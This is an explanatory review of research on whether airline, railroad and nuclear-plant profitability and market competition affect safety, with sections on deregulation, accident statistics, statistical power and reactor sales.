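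Estimated accident risk is highest when an airline's profit is exactly on target, and it falls as profit moves away from the target in either direction. If the effect compounds, an airline 20% above or below its target has about 14% less risk than one exactly on target.

Madsen based the study on the behavioural theory of the firm, as The Daily Universe reported in *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). In this theory, which follows Cyert and March, managers judge results against an aspiration level, or target. Suppose an airline's target is a margin of 5%, and spending less on safety would add one percentage point. An airline with a margin of 4.5% would then meet its target. At 12% it would not need the saving, and at −5% it would still fall far short. The temptation to cut safety spending is strongest when the target is just within reach. Madsen doubts that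 managers consciously decide to cut safety to meet a target, and argues that people take risks to achieve goals without realising it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that desperate firms gamble, which implies that airlines far below their targets should be the most dangerous. Part of the explanation may be that an airline can be far below its target without being close to bankruptcy, for example if its margin falls from 15% to 5%. An airline that has lost money every year for a decade may be nearly bankrupt but still close to its target, because the target is based on its past results. Airlines whose profits have collapsed may also shrink, retiring their oldest aircraft and laying off their least experienced pilots, which could make them safer for reasons unrelated to targets.

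This hill-shaped pattern might explain why earlier studies disagreed. Higher profits go with fewer accidents among airlines that are mostly above their profit targets, but with more accidents among airlines that are mostly below them. If a sample is spread evenly across both sides, a method like Rose's would find no relationship. Her results therefore fit Madsen's only if most of the variation in her data came from airlines above their targets. That seems unlikely for the small airlines in her incident data, which made heavy losses more often than the large ones but still reported more incidents when their margins were low.

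Rose suggested extra inspections for smaller airlines in financial difficulty, whereas Madsen suggested concentrating on airlines close to their financial goals. An inspector who followed Madsen's advice would focus less on an airline whose profits had just collapsed.

Madsen's theory implies that a very profitable firm gains extra safety only from profits above its usual level, and only temporarily. Suppose a firm's margin jumps from 5% to 15% and stays there, and its target moves halfway to the latest result each year. The firm is 10 points above its target in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth. If Madsen's 7% applied to every 10 points of margin, the firm's accident risk would be 7% below the peak in the first year, then 3.6%, 1.8% and 0.9% below it. Eventually a firm that earns 15% every year is as close to its target as one that earns 3% every year,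 so under the theory both are at peak accident risk. Managers also compare themselves with similar firms, so a company that far outperforms its rivals might stay above its target for longer.

Madsen expected to find the same pattern in nuclear power, mining and shipping, but did not examine data from those industries.

### Market concentration

None of these results shows how safety depends on competition. Stamolampros measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole domestic US market. Between 1990 and 2014 the index ranged from 0.079, equivalent to about thirteen equal-sized airlines, to 0.139, equivalent to about seven. A 1% rise in the index was associated with about 2.9% fewer accidents (coefficient −2.855, standard error 1.520), but this is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate is significant at the 5% level in fifteen of the twenty alternative models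 in the study's appendix, but these use the same accidents and index, so they add little independent evidence.

A more serious problem is that the model uses the change in concentration since the previous month instead of its level. If a merger permanently raised the index by 10%, the model would predict 24% fewer accidents in the month of the merger. A month later the index would have stopped changing, and the predicted number of accidents would return almost to its previous level. If airlines with more market power spent their extra profits on training or newer aircraft, the benefit would instead take years to appear and would last.

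Sleiman (2021), in the dissertation *Aviation Economics*, examined injuries in 850 accidents and incidents involving US airlines from 1995 to 2018. Events had more injuries when competition was greater, as measured by an index that falls as competition rises. The coefficient is 1.727 (standard error 0.774), which implies that a 0.015 fall in the index multiplies expected injuries by 5.6. Sleiman concludes that airlines in a less competitive market reinvest part of their extra profits in safety. But the analysis includes neither profits nor safety spending, so it cannot test this explanation.

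The estimate is too large to take literally. The index varied only between 0.072 and 0.125 over the whole period, yet across that range the coefficient implies almost 500 times as many injuries per event at the most competitive end as at the least competitive. A few disasters also strongly influence the result. The average event injured or killed 1.4 people, but one had 265 victims, more than a fifth of the total.

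The study also leaves out how often accidents happen. If more competition doubled the number of both crashes and minor mishaps, injuries per event would stay the same, even though flying had become twice as dangerous. If more concentration led to many more minor mishaps, injuries per event would fall, and concentration would appear to make flying safer.

### Concentration and the falling accident trend

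The national index has a single value each month for all airlines, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Over the decades covered by these studies, mergers reduced the number of airlines while better cockpit technology, radar and data sharing made flying safer. If the accident rate fell by 5% a year and the index rose by 3% a year for unrelated reasons, a simple regression would associate each 1% rise in concentration with a 1.7% lower accident rate, even though concentration had no effect.

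To try to prevent this false correlation, Stamolampros used monthly changes and a time trend, and Sleiman estimated a separate effect for each year. These methods remove most of the false correlation, but they also remove most of the variation needed to test the effect of market power. If a merger gives an airline ten years of higher profits and better maintenance, most of the benefit appears as a difference between years, and the year effects absorb it. The remaining variation is within each year and includes seasonal changes in schedules. If the largest airlines carry a bigger share of passengers in months with better weather, for example, concentration will appear to prevent accidents.

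The data also contain less information than the number of events suggests, because Sleiman's 850 events share at most 288 different values of the index, one for each month. The standard errors allow for similarities between events at the same airline but not between events in the same month, so they may make the result look more precise than it is.

A national index can also hide local monopolies. If ten airlines of equal size each flew routes that no other airline served, the index would be only 0.1, even though no passenger had a choice. A better test would measure the competition that each airline faces. Phillips and Sertsios built such a measure for their study of service quality by counting the airlines on each route and weighting the routes by passengers. In the same year, one airline might have a single rival on its typical route and another might have four, while both used the same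 air traffic control system and similar aircraft. Researchers could follow the two over several years and compare how their accident records changed as competition on their routes changed. This comparison, which neither of the concentration studies makes, would remove the industry-wide trend without removing the lasting effects of market power.

*Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), a student project at the University of Essex, applied a version of Rose's model to 40 US airlines from 2010 to 2019, after a wave of bankruptcies and mergers. It found no significant link between margins and accidents across all airlines. When it divided them by size, higher margins went with fewer accidents at small and medium airlines but more at large ones. For a large airline, the coefficient implies 36% more accidents in the year after a margin ten percentage points higher, though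 this is significant only at the 10% level. The project suggests that weaker competition may have led large airlines to put profits before safety, but it does not measure competition. Its data also look doubtful, because the average accident rate it reports for 2010 is equivalent to 92 per million departures, about thirty times the rate in Rose's sample in the early 1980s. This is probably due to an error in the data or the units, so the result for large airlines deserves little weight.

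### Testing for effects when accidents are rare

Severe accidents are now so rare that even a well-designed study might miss a real effect. Sleiman (2021) reports that after a crash in February 2009 killed everyone on board, US airlines carried about 8 billion passengers without another fatal crash. Khadivar and colleagues report a worldwide rate of 1.93 accidents of all kinds per million departures in 2021.

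Rose's estimates imply that the less profitable half of airlines would have about 12% more accidents than the more profitable half. If *N* accidents are divided between two groups with equal numbers of flights, the standard error of the log of the ratio between their accident rates is about 2/√*N*. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

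2.8 × 2/√*N* = ln(1.12)

This gives an *N* of about 2,400. There were about 51 accidents a year in the period Madsen studied, so collecting that many would take almost half a century. Rose estimated an effect about three times as large for fatal accidents, so about 270 of those would be enough, but collecting them would take about 270 years at one fatal accident a year.

Total accidents have remained common enough to study partly because the definition includes many minor events, such as a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence or a truck denting a parked aircraft. Of the 850 events in Sleiman's data, 291 caused no damage to the aircraft and only 19 destroyed it. A modern study with hundreds of accidents therefore mostly measures minor mishaps, which financial pressure may affect differently from catastrophic failures.

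With so little data, a study that finds no link between profits and safety is weak evidence that none exists. Significant results are also unreliable, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. In a study of 500 accidents, the difference between the two groups would have to be at least 19% to count as significant, so if the true difference were 12%, every significant estimate in the right direction would overstate it.

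Researchers can study more accidents by combining data from several countries, as *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) did with a sample of 372 airlines. But airlines in different countries have different regulators, airports and terrain, and these differences may affect safety more than profits do. Researchers can instead study more frequent problems, such as incidents, safety violations or lost luggage, but it is uncertain how well any of these predicts a crash.

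## Safety after US airlines and railroads were deregulated

Deregulation tests whether protection from competition makes an industry safer more directly than a national concentration index does, because Congress removed the protection from whole industries. After airline deregulation began in 1978, accident rates stayed well below earlier levels, although financial distress, inexperienced new airlines and a shift to small commuter planes may together have caused about ten deaths a year. The railroads, largely deregulated in 1980, became more profitable and much safer.

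### What changed in 1978

For four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001) describes how this protected airlines. (The Commission requested the report, which also covers railroads and British nuclear power, because states were starting to deregulate electricity.) Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. It set fares to yield a 12% return if planes flew 55% full, and generally refused to let airlines with lower costs charge less. It gave struggling airlines preference for the most profitable routes or helped them merge, and it never allowed one to go bankrupt.

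The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the controls on entry and fares. It did not change safety regulation, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set standards and inspected airlines. If airlines had been funding safety from the profits that those controls protected, accidents should have risen once competition eroded the profits. The increase should have been largest in accidents that airlines can prevent, such as those caused by equipment failure or pilot error.

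Deregulation reduced airlines' protection from competition, but its effect on their average profits was less clear. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) cites studies showing that regulated airlines had already given up much of their profit by spending to compete on service. After deregulation in 1978, some airlines prospered and dozens failed. Alfred Kahn, who had championed deregulation as chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, later called the industry's profit record "dismal". Any effect on safety could therefore have come from lower profits, the new threat of bankruptcy or the arrival of inexperienced competitors.

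### Accidents before and after

In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn (1987) sorted accidents on domestic scheduled flights by the event that set them off. The table shows accidents per million departures for the jet airlines that already flew between states before 1978.

| Main cause | 1970–78 | 1979–85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
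| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| All causes, including others | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

Accidents caused by equipment failure fell the most, whereas widespread cuts in maintenance would have increased them. Their rate rose by about half in 1986–88 but was still less than half the rate before deregulation. Injuries to airline workers and the cost of airlines' insurance also fell after 1978.

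But accident rates had been falling long before 1978, so it is more useful to compare them with the earlier trend. In her 1991 review, Rose fitted a trend to 1955–77 and extended it. Accident rates stayed close to this line up to 1990, although they were slightly above it in the last four years. But when Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, fitted a trend to 1960–78, he found that the accident rate levelled off after about 1980 and was far above the extended line by 1996.

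The starting year probably explains much of the disagreement. The accident rate fell by only 0.4% a year in the 1950s, but by 5.6% a year in the 1960s and 8.2% in the 1970s. At the pace of the 1950s it would have fallen by 7% between 1978 and 1996, and at the pace of the 1970s by 79%. Including the late 1950s therefore makes the earlier trend flatter, so safety after deregulation compares better with it. Savage repeated Rose's statistical test with data up to 1996 and still found no significant break at deregulation.

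Savage doubts that deregulation caused the plateau. Jet aircraft and better air traffic control had brought rapid gains in the 1960s and 1970s, and nothing comparable followed. Boeing 727s and DC-9s from that period were still central to the domestic fleet in 1996. The timing also suggests another cause, at least for deaths. According to *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents*, the risk of death on established airlines stopped falling by the mid-1970s, before deregulation, and showed no trend from 1975 to 1989.

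### Less maintenance without more engine failures

In a 1993 study, Mark Kennet examined jet engine maintenance, one of the precautions that critics expected airlines to cut. He had the complete histories of 42 engines at seven airlines between 1964 and 1988, including hundreds of repair-shop visits and about 100 in-flight shutdowns. After deregulation, airlines ran their engines longer between overhauls, but in-flight shutdowns did not become more common. For one of the two engine types, they became significantly rarer.

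Regulated airlines may therefore have spent some of their slack on maintenance that did little for safety. Some overhauls may even do harm, because mechanics can make mistakes during them. But Kennet's analysis did not account for the age of the engines, and engine shutdowns are a poor measure of other hazards, such as corrosion or inadequate pilot training.

Some airlines did cut corners dangerously. The FAA fined Eastern Air Lines $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged supervisors and employees with falsifying maintenance records. Eastern admitted some of the charges. The company was financially weak and in a bitter dispute with its unions. Both problems had begun before 1978, so deregulation may have increased the pressure without creating it.

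### New airlines

The clearest evidence that deregulation harmed safety comes from airlines that could not have entered the market before it. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) compared the chance of being killed on a flight at established and new jet airlines from 1979 to 1986. The chance was 1 in 11.8 million at the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 at nineteen new ones. For all domestic jets it was 1 in 7.4 million, down from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78. Barnett and Higgins concluded that flying had become much safer, but that without the new airlines the risk would have been 1 in 11.8 million. On that reasoning, deregulation made the average flight about 60% riskier than it would otherwise have been.

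The calculation rests on just three fatal crashes among the new airlines. Three crashes could plausibly result from a true risk that would produce, on average, anywhere from less than one crash to almost nine. One of the three airlines, World Airways, had flown charter passengers for years before it started scheduled flights, so it was already experienced. McKenzie objects that Barnett and Higgins assumed deregulation had no effect on the established airlines, which may have become safer as extra traffic gave them more experience.

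Studies of all accidents, of which there are many more, mostly found new airlines no worse than established ones. William Evans estimated that new airlines had fewer than half as many accidents per departure, other things equal. But a later GAO study, summarised in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, found that from 1990 to 1994 airlines no more than five years old had 6.0 accidents per million departures, against 3.6 at established airlines. The problems appeared after the first year, possibly because fleets grew faster than the organisations managing them.

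### The shift to commuter airlines

The Board had also required airlines to serve small towns at a loss. Once deregulation let them drop these routes, jet airlines handed many of them to commuter airlines flying small propeller planes. From 1979 to 1985, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, more than three times the rate of 0.38 on the large established airlines.

This exaggerates the danger of the change. Most of the replacements were large commuter airlines, which had 0.67 deaths per million boardings. They also made fewer stops, which reduced the risk because most of the danger in flying comes from take-offs and landings. On a sample of 60 routes, the average number of take-offs per trip fell from 1.59 to 1.30. Multiplying each death rate by the number of take-offs gives 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet and 0.87 by commuter plane, an increase of 45%.

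The improvement in commuter airline safety over the same period owed much to stricter regulation. In 1978, the year of deregulation, the FAA tightened its rules on commuter airlines' pilot qualifications, training and maintenance. The death rate over the next seven years was less than half that of 1970–78. The smallest commuter airlines became much safer, while the safety of the twenty largest, many of which probably already met the new standards, hardly changed.

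### Savage's estimate of the cost

Savage combined the main concerns into a rough estimate of 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year:

- New jet airlines account for 1.3 deaths. They made 145,000 departures a year, and Savage assumed they were 50% more dangerous than established airlines, which had about 17.7 deaths per million departures.
- Airlines in financial distress account for 2.5. Carriers that had recently been bankrupt made 960,000 departures a year, and Rose's estimates imply that very low margins raise the accident rate by 14.8%.
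- The move from jets to commuter planes accounts for between 5.2 and 8.

Only the second figure depends on a link between profits and safety. It could be too low because Savage applied Rose's estimate for all accidents, and her estimate for fatal accidents was about three times as large, which would raise the figure to at least 7. It could also be too high, because the death rate comes from 1992–96, when there were unusually many deadly crashes, and because some of the bankrupt airlines might have struggled under regulation too.

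Lower fares also led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is far more dangerous. Savage estimates that this saved 200 to 300 lives a year. Other estimates range from 27 to 1,700, although Rose considers the highest implausible because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel came from people who would otherwise have driven. Even the lowest estimate is more than twice Savage's upper estimate of the extra deaths in the air. The lives saved on the road matter for judging deregulation as a policy, but they are not evidence that competition made airlines more careful.

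### Why a falling accident rate does not settle the question

The accident rate can fall even if a policy keeps it higher than it would otherwise be. If better technology alone would have reduced the established airlines' rate from 5.28 accidents per million departures to 2.20, and deregulation raised that by 10%, the rate would be the 2.42 that Oster and Zorn observed. The harm from deregulation would not be visible in the overall 54% fall. As with the national concentration index, no unaffected group of airlines is available for comparison.

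The worldwide record suggests that technology and training have improved safety enough to hide such an effect. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports that the risk of being killed on a flight has roughly halved every decade across countries with very different airline markets, and that it fell by closer to a factor of three in the latest decade.

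Harm could also take years to appear. An airline that cuts its training budget still has the pilots it trained earlier, its newer aircraft and its stock of spare parts. A recession and the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike also delayed some of the growth in traffic, so the first few years were not a full test of how deregulation affected safety.

Meanwhile, government supervision weakened. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of FAA inspectors per airline fell from about four to 1.5. The agency said that certifying new airlines meant routine inspections were "mostly left undone". Moses and Savage argue that any harm from this should count as a failure of government, separate from the effect of competition on airlines' own decisions. Accident totals cannot separate these two effects, but they make a large increase in danger unlikely, since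 safety held up despite more competition, weaker finances and fewer inspectors per airline.

### How markets punish a crash

One reason competition need not damage safety is that a crash costs an airline money. In a 1988 study, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman measured this loss using share prices around 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a sudden drop after a crash, beyond any movement in the wider market, shows how much investors think the crash will cost the owners. In the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline lost an average of 1.3% of its stock-market value on the first trading day, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

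Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by fault. After 34 crashes that involved pilot error, airlines lost 2.3% of their value in two days, about $31 million. Higher insurance premiums explained about a third to a half of the loss. The drop was about half as large when the airline was not to blame, but the difference could be due to chance.

These penalties are small compared with the harm. Savage values each life saved at between $1.5 million and $4 million, so the deaths alone in a crash that kills 100 people amount to $150 million to $400 million of harm. The $12 million loss is between 3% and 8% of that. Much of the gap exists because insurers pay most of the compensation and the cost of replacing the aircraft. Premiums depend mainly on the whole industry's safety record, as Moses and Savage point out, so a careless airline passes much of the cost of a crash to its competitors.

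Passengers do little to punish airlines for crashes. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked that model avoided it for two weeks, but bookings were nearly back to normal within two months. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost almost no traffic after crashes before deregulation, and 10% to 15% of one month's traffic after crashes since deregulation. Passengers may punish a crash more readily when they have more airlines to choose from, which would make market power a threat to safety. But the estimate for the period after deregulation comes from only 13 accidents and is barely distinguishable from zero.

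A single accident reveals little about an airline's safety standards, so a small share-price reaction to one crash does not prove that reputation fails to encourage safety. Rose notes that investors and passengers could punish an airline severely if they discovered that it had been neglecting safety, and that fear of this could prevent the neglect. The share-price studies cannot distinguish between an effective threat that is rarely carried out and no threat.

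Regulators can impose larger losses. After a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people in 1979, shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. The company's shares hardly reacted to the Sioux City crash ten years later, although early reports blamed the aircraft's design. The FAA did not ground the fleet that time, so investors in 1979 may have been responding more to the regulator than to any loss of reputation.

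### Railroads before and after the Staggers Act

Regulation had impoverished the railroads instead of protecting their profits. The Interstate Commerce Commission stopped them from cutting prices to compete with trucks and made it hard to abandon lines that lost money. By 1973 several railroads in the north-east faced bankruptcy. Trains still had to run and unions resisted job cuts, so track maintenance was one of the few costs that managers could reduce quickly. Railroads were also introducing heavier cars, which put more strain on the neglected track. Derailments and collisions caused by bad track rose by about 80% between 1975 and 1978.

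The Staggers Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own prices, sign private contracts with customers and drop unprofitable lines more easily. Over the next decade, inflation-adjusted labour costs per ton carried one mile fell by 56%, and profits rose even though revenue declined. By 1985, annual investment in track was about 4.5 times its 1975 level. The annual number of derailments and collisions rose by half between 1975 and 1979, but had fallen to about 40% of its 1975 level by the mid-1990s.

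This evidence is more about financial recovery than market power. The railroads recovered mainly by cutting costs, and they spent part of the gain on repairs they had been putting off. They did not recover by charging captive customers more, since prices fell by more than half after inflation between 1980 and the late 1990s, according to their trade association.

An earlier study by Devra Golbe supports the same mechanism. Golbe examined 70 to 90 large railroads a year from 1963 to 1967. Among the unprofitable railroads, those with smaller losses had fewer accidents, while among the profitable ones, profits and accidents had no clear relationship. A shortage of cash would explain both findings, but only 9 to 16 of the railroads were unprofitable in any year.

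The Staggers Act cannot explain all of the improvement in safety, because accidents caused by bad track peaked in 1978, two years before the Act passed. Federal safety inspectors began checking much more track that year. A 1976 law had also provided more than $4 billion in subsidies and loan guarantees, which may have paid for some of the early repairs. Railroads' own spending on track increased most after 1982, when most of the fall in these accidents had already happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report concludes that better finances "probably played a critical role", but given the timing, regulation and public money could also have contributed a good deal.

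### Profitable railroads with fewer staff

Once the railroads had recovered, further prosperity improved safety less. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration, the industry's safety regulator, told Congress that the train accident rate was "basically flat" between 1985 and 1993. Mergers reduced the number of large railroads from 30 in 1976 to nine in 1999, and the biggest five earned 94% of the industry's revenue. Large freight railroads cut their workforce by 62% between 1976 and 1996, while traffic grew.

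In the seven months after Union Pacific took over Southern Pacific in 1996, three accidents killed seven employees. Federal investigators blamed too few staff, fatigue, poor supervision and weak dispatching (directing trains along the line). After cuts to clerical staff, supervisors had so much paperwork that they could not do their safety work. The regulator said it had seen no warning signs beforehand. It and the agency that approves railroad mergers later proposed that companies submit a safety plan before merging.

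In the 2010s most large railroads adopted precision scheduled railroading, which uses longer trains, fixed timetables, and fewer workers and locomotives. Norfolk Southern, one of the two railroads that dominate rail freight in the eastern United States, had an operating margin of about 38% in 2022. On 3 February 2023 one of its trains derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Thirty-eight cars left the track, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials. Three days later, responders deliberately released and burned vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, from five tank cars.

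The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in 2024 that an overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment. Trackside sensors measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature, then 103°F above it and, about 20 miles further on, 253°F above it. Only the last reading was high enough to alert the crew, and it came too late to prevent the derailment. The Board found that the burning was unnecessary, and that Norfolk Southern and its contractors had misrepresented the danger of an explosion to the official in charge.

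The Board's statement of probable cause does not mention staffing or train length, so the accident does not prove that lean operations were to blame. One derailment also cannot show that profitable railroads are less safe than poor ones. But Norfolk Southern was profitable enough to easily afford more sensors or a lower alarm threshold. A shortage of cash, which can explain the broken track of the 1970s, therefore cannot explain the 20-mile gaps between its sensors.

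## Nuclear plants sold by price-regulated utilities

Between 1999 and 2007, as states deregulated electricity, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. The other 55 stayed with utilities, which gives researchers a comparison group that they lack for airline deregulation, which affected every US airline at once. The sold reactors went on to produce much more electricity. Their safety records improved or stayed about the same, depending on the study, but those records cover fairly minor events and are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

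### From guaranteed costs to market prices

For four decades, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. A utility typically had the exclusive right to supply an area, at prices that covered its operating costs plus a return on its investments. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, explain that utilities therefore had little reason to keep their reactors running. When a reactor broke down, the utility ran its more expensive coal or gas plants more, and customers' bills rose to cover the difference. State regulators could refuse to pass on the cost, but they rarely did, because they found it hard to tell bad management from bad luck and did not want to appear to discourage safety shutdowns.

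The buyers, known as independent power producers, earned nothing from a reactor that was not running. At a typical price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors takes in $120,000 an hour and spends about $14,000 of that on fuel. Most of its other costs, including staff, are the same whether or not it runs. A year-long shutdown of the whole plant would therefore cost its owner more than $900 million.

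The sales exposed reactors to competition, but reactors still earned large operating profits because gas and coal plants, which cost more to run, usually set the market price. Reactor owners therefore had a lot to gain from every hour of operation, so the case is poor evidence about struggling firms.

This incentive could also exist without competition. From 1988, the regulated owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California received a fixed price for each unit of electricity the plant produced, and output rose substantially. Similar schemes elsewhere had mixed success.

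### Preventing faults or running through them

An owner who loses money during every shutdown has good reason to replace worn parts and train operators well, but also to keep a reactor running when it should stop. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, worry most about price spikes. Wholesale prices averaged $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour in most US markets, but reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011.

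Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs a three-day shutdown to replace a worn pump, and waiting a week carries a 2% risk that the pump fails and closes the reactor for a year. If power sells for $55 per megawatt-hour and running costs are $15, a year's closure costs about $350 million, so waiting has an expected cost of $7 million. In an ordinary week, the repair costs the same in lost revenue now or later, so the owner gains nothing by waiting. But if a heatwave is about to push the price to $3,000 for ten hours, shutting down now costs about $29 million more than shutting down next week. An owner who cared only about profit would then wait, while a utility with regulated prices would not have this incentive because its price would not rise during the heatwave.

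Davis and Wolfram used daily records from 2001 to 2009 to test whether independent producers put off shutdowns when electricity prices were high. If so, their reactors' operating days should have followed prices more closely than those of the utilities' reactors, but they did not. One reason is that both kinds of owner already scheduled most refuelling and maintenance for spring and autumn, when electricity is cheap. However, the test used daily average prices, so it could easily miss a repair that an owner postponed because of a few very expensive hours.

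### More electricity with fewer staff

Davis and Wolfram compared the change in output at sold reactors with the change at the others, using monthly data from 1970 to 2009. The sales raised output by about 10 percentage points of a reactor's design capacity, and the extra output was worth around $2.5 billion a year in total. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the gain with more years of data.

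Most of the extra output came from shorter and fewer shutdowns, which gave each sold reactor about two more weeks of operation a year. The new owners also seem to have raised some reactors' maximum power, which requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission. Sold and unsold reactors both ran at about 98% of their current maximum when operating, so there is no sign that the new owners pushed their reactors harder from day to day.

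The sales also concentrated the industry. By 2009 three companies ran more than a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with many reactors can employ its own refuelling specialists and spread good practice between plants, but this explains little of the gain in output. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with about half a percentage point more output, and the average operator added only three or four reactors. This is evidence about company size more than market power, because an operator that runs its reactors around the clock has little scope to raise prices by withholding supply.

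Employment fell by 18% at the six sold plants with usable data, and by about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. This fits the quiet-life argument that sheltered managers tolerate excess staff, though six plants is a small sample. Critics of the sales had feared staff cuts like these, which makes the safety record more important.

The sold reactors had performed poorly before their sale. Ten reactors shut for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, after the Commission's inspectors found dozens of problems, and utilities later sold seven of them. Those seven might have recovered under any owner. When Davis and Wolfram excluded the long shutdowns, the gain in output shrank but remained large. States, rather than companies, mostly decided whether reactors were sold. In every state but Michigan, utilities sold either all of the reactors or none, so buyers had little chance to pick the most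 promising ones.

### Did safety change?

The main study of safety, Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), used a difference-in-differences method to compare sold reactors with those that remained under price regulation. The method matters because nuclear safety was already improving quickly before most of the sales. *Nuclear Power in Deregulated Markets*, a 2001 essay by industry consultants Numark and MacDougall, reports that significant safety events fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.03 in 1999.

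Hausman examined four main measures:

- initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction, such as emergency shutdowns
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions, which the Commission takes over more serious violations
- workers' exposure to radiation

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors also ran for more of the year, which gave them more opportunity for problems. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved maintenance and management to avoid costly shutdowns, and that this benefited both safety and output.

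Using several measures is important because each could fall without a reactor becoming safer. An owner determined to keep a reactor running might have fewer shutdowns because it tolerates more faults, although safety systems trigger automatic shutdowns regardless of what the owner wants. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during maintenance, so shorter maintenance periods would reduce exposure even if the plant were no safer. A fall in fires is harder to attribute to something other than improved safety, but fires are rare.

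Hausman describes the individual estimates as "noisy", though the pattern held up in several versions of the analysis. Davis and Wolfram's estimate for automatic emergency shutdowns illustrates the noise. Their data contained 831 of these shutdowns from 1999 to 2009, or 0.73 per reactor each year. Sales were associated with about 30% fewer shutdowns, which would mean roughly ten fewer a year across the 48 sold reactors. If sales had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% fewer shutdowns to 5% more. The result is better evidence against a large deterioration than for an improvement. A plain graph shows shutdowns falling at both sold and unsold reactors, with little sign of divergence.

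### The dispute over 2008 and 2009

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events and found several problems with the data and methods. After they corrected these, the improvement was much smaller and less statistically significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, it was no longer significant. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*.

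The effect depends on only two years, so it should be treated with caution. The benefit may have appeared late because the new owners needed several years to improve their plants. High electricity prices could also have strengthened the incentive to avoid shutdowns, but this explanation fits 2008 and not 2009. The price of natural gas, which often sets the price of electricity, reached a record high in 2008 and fell sharply the next year. The sold reactors may also have had two good years by chance.

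Neither side found that safety deteriorated, but Lei and Tsai's result partly reflects the limits of their data. At 0.73 emergency shutdowns per reactor each year, 103 reactors would have about 530 between 2001 and 2007. By the formula used earlier for airline accidents, the two groups' rates would have to differ by about 19% for the difference to be statistically significant. Uncertainty about how the groups compared before the sales raises that threshold, so Lei and Tsai could have missed a modest deterioration. Davis and Wolfram's tighter limit of 5% relies on data that include 2008 and 2009.

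The US experience may also be unusually favourable. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended the work on output to reactors worldwide and found that electricity reforms had widely varying effects on reliability, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. US reactors were also more reliable than those in other rich countries that had deregulated earlier and more thoroughly, so something besides market prices must have contributed.

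### Inspectors and the power to close a plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated safety at both sold and unsold reactors. It had inspectors based at every plant and could order a reactor to close. Hausman's explanation depends heavily on this power, because a safety violation costs the owner far more if it leads to a shutdown. Independent producers, unlike utilities, could not pass that cost on to customers. The market therefore made the threat of a shutdown more effective, but it did not replace the regulator.

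Some separate evidence suggests that scrutiny improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that had longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This correlation may not be causal, because states that intervened in licensing might also have watched their reactors more closely afterwards.

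Hausman warns that the results might not hold under weaker rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now revising many of its rules. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, the Commission has drafted more than 20 new rules under an executive order, including one that reconsiders the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Results from the 2000s cannot show whether looser rules would make reactors less safe.

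The regulator matters even more at a plant that is about to close. Its owner has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument about a firm's last period. Cheap gas makes skipped repairs more likely because it lowers the price of electricity. If that price falls from $60 to $30 while fuel costs stay at $7, a reactor's margin over fuel falls from $53 to $23, and the owner loses less than half as much for each hour the reactor is down.

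### How reactor owners police one another

The industry also supervises itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO teams visit each plant to examine its equipment, procedures, staff and management, and INPO briefs the owner's chief executive in person. Once a year it gathers the chief executives and shows them every company's grade, from one to five, a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment".

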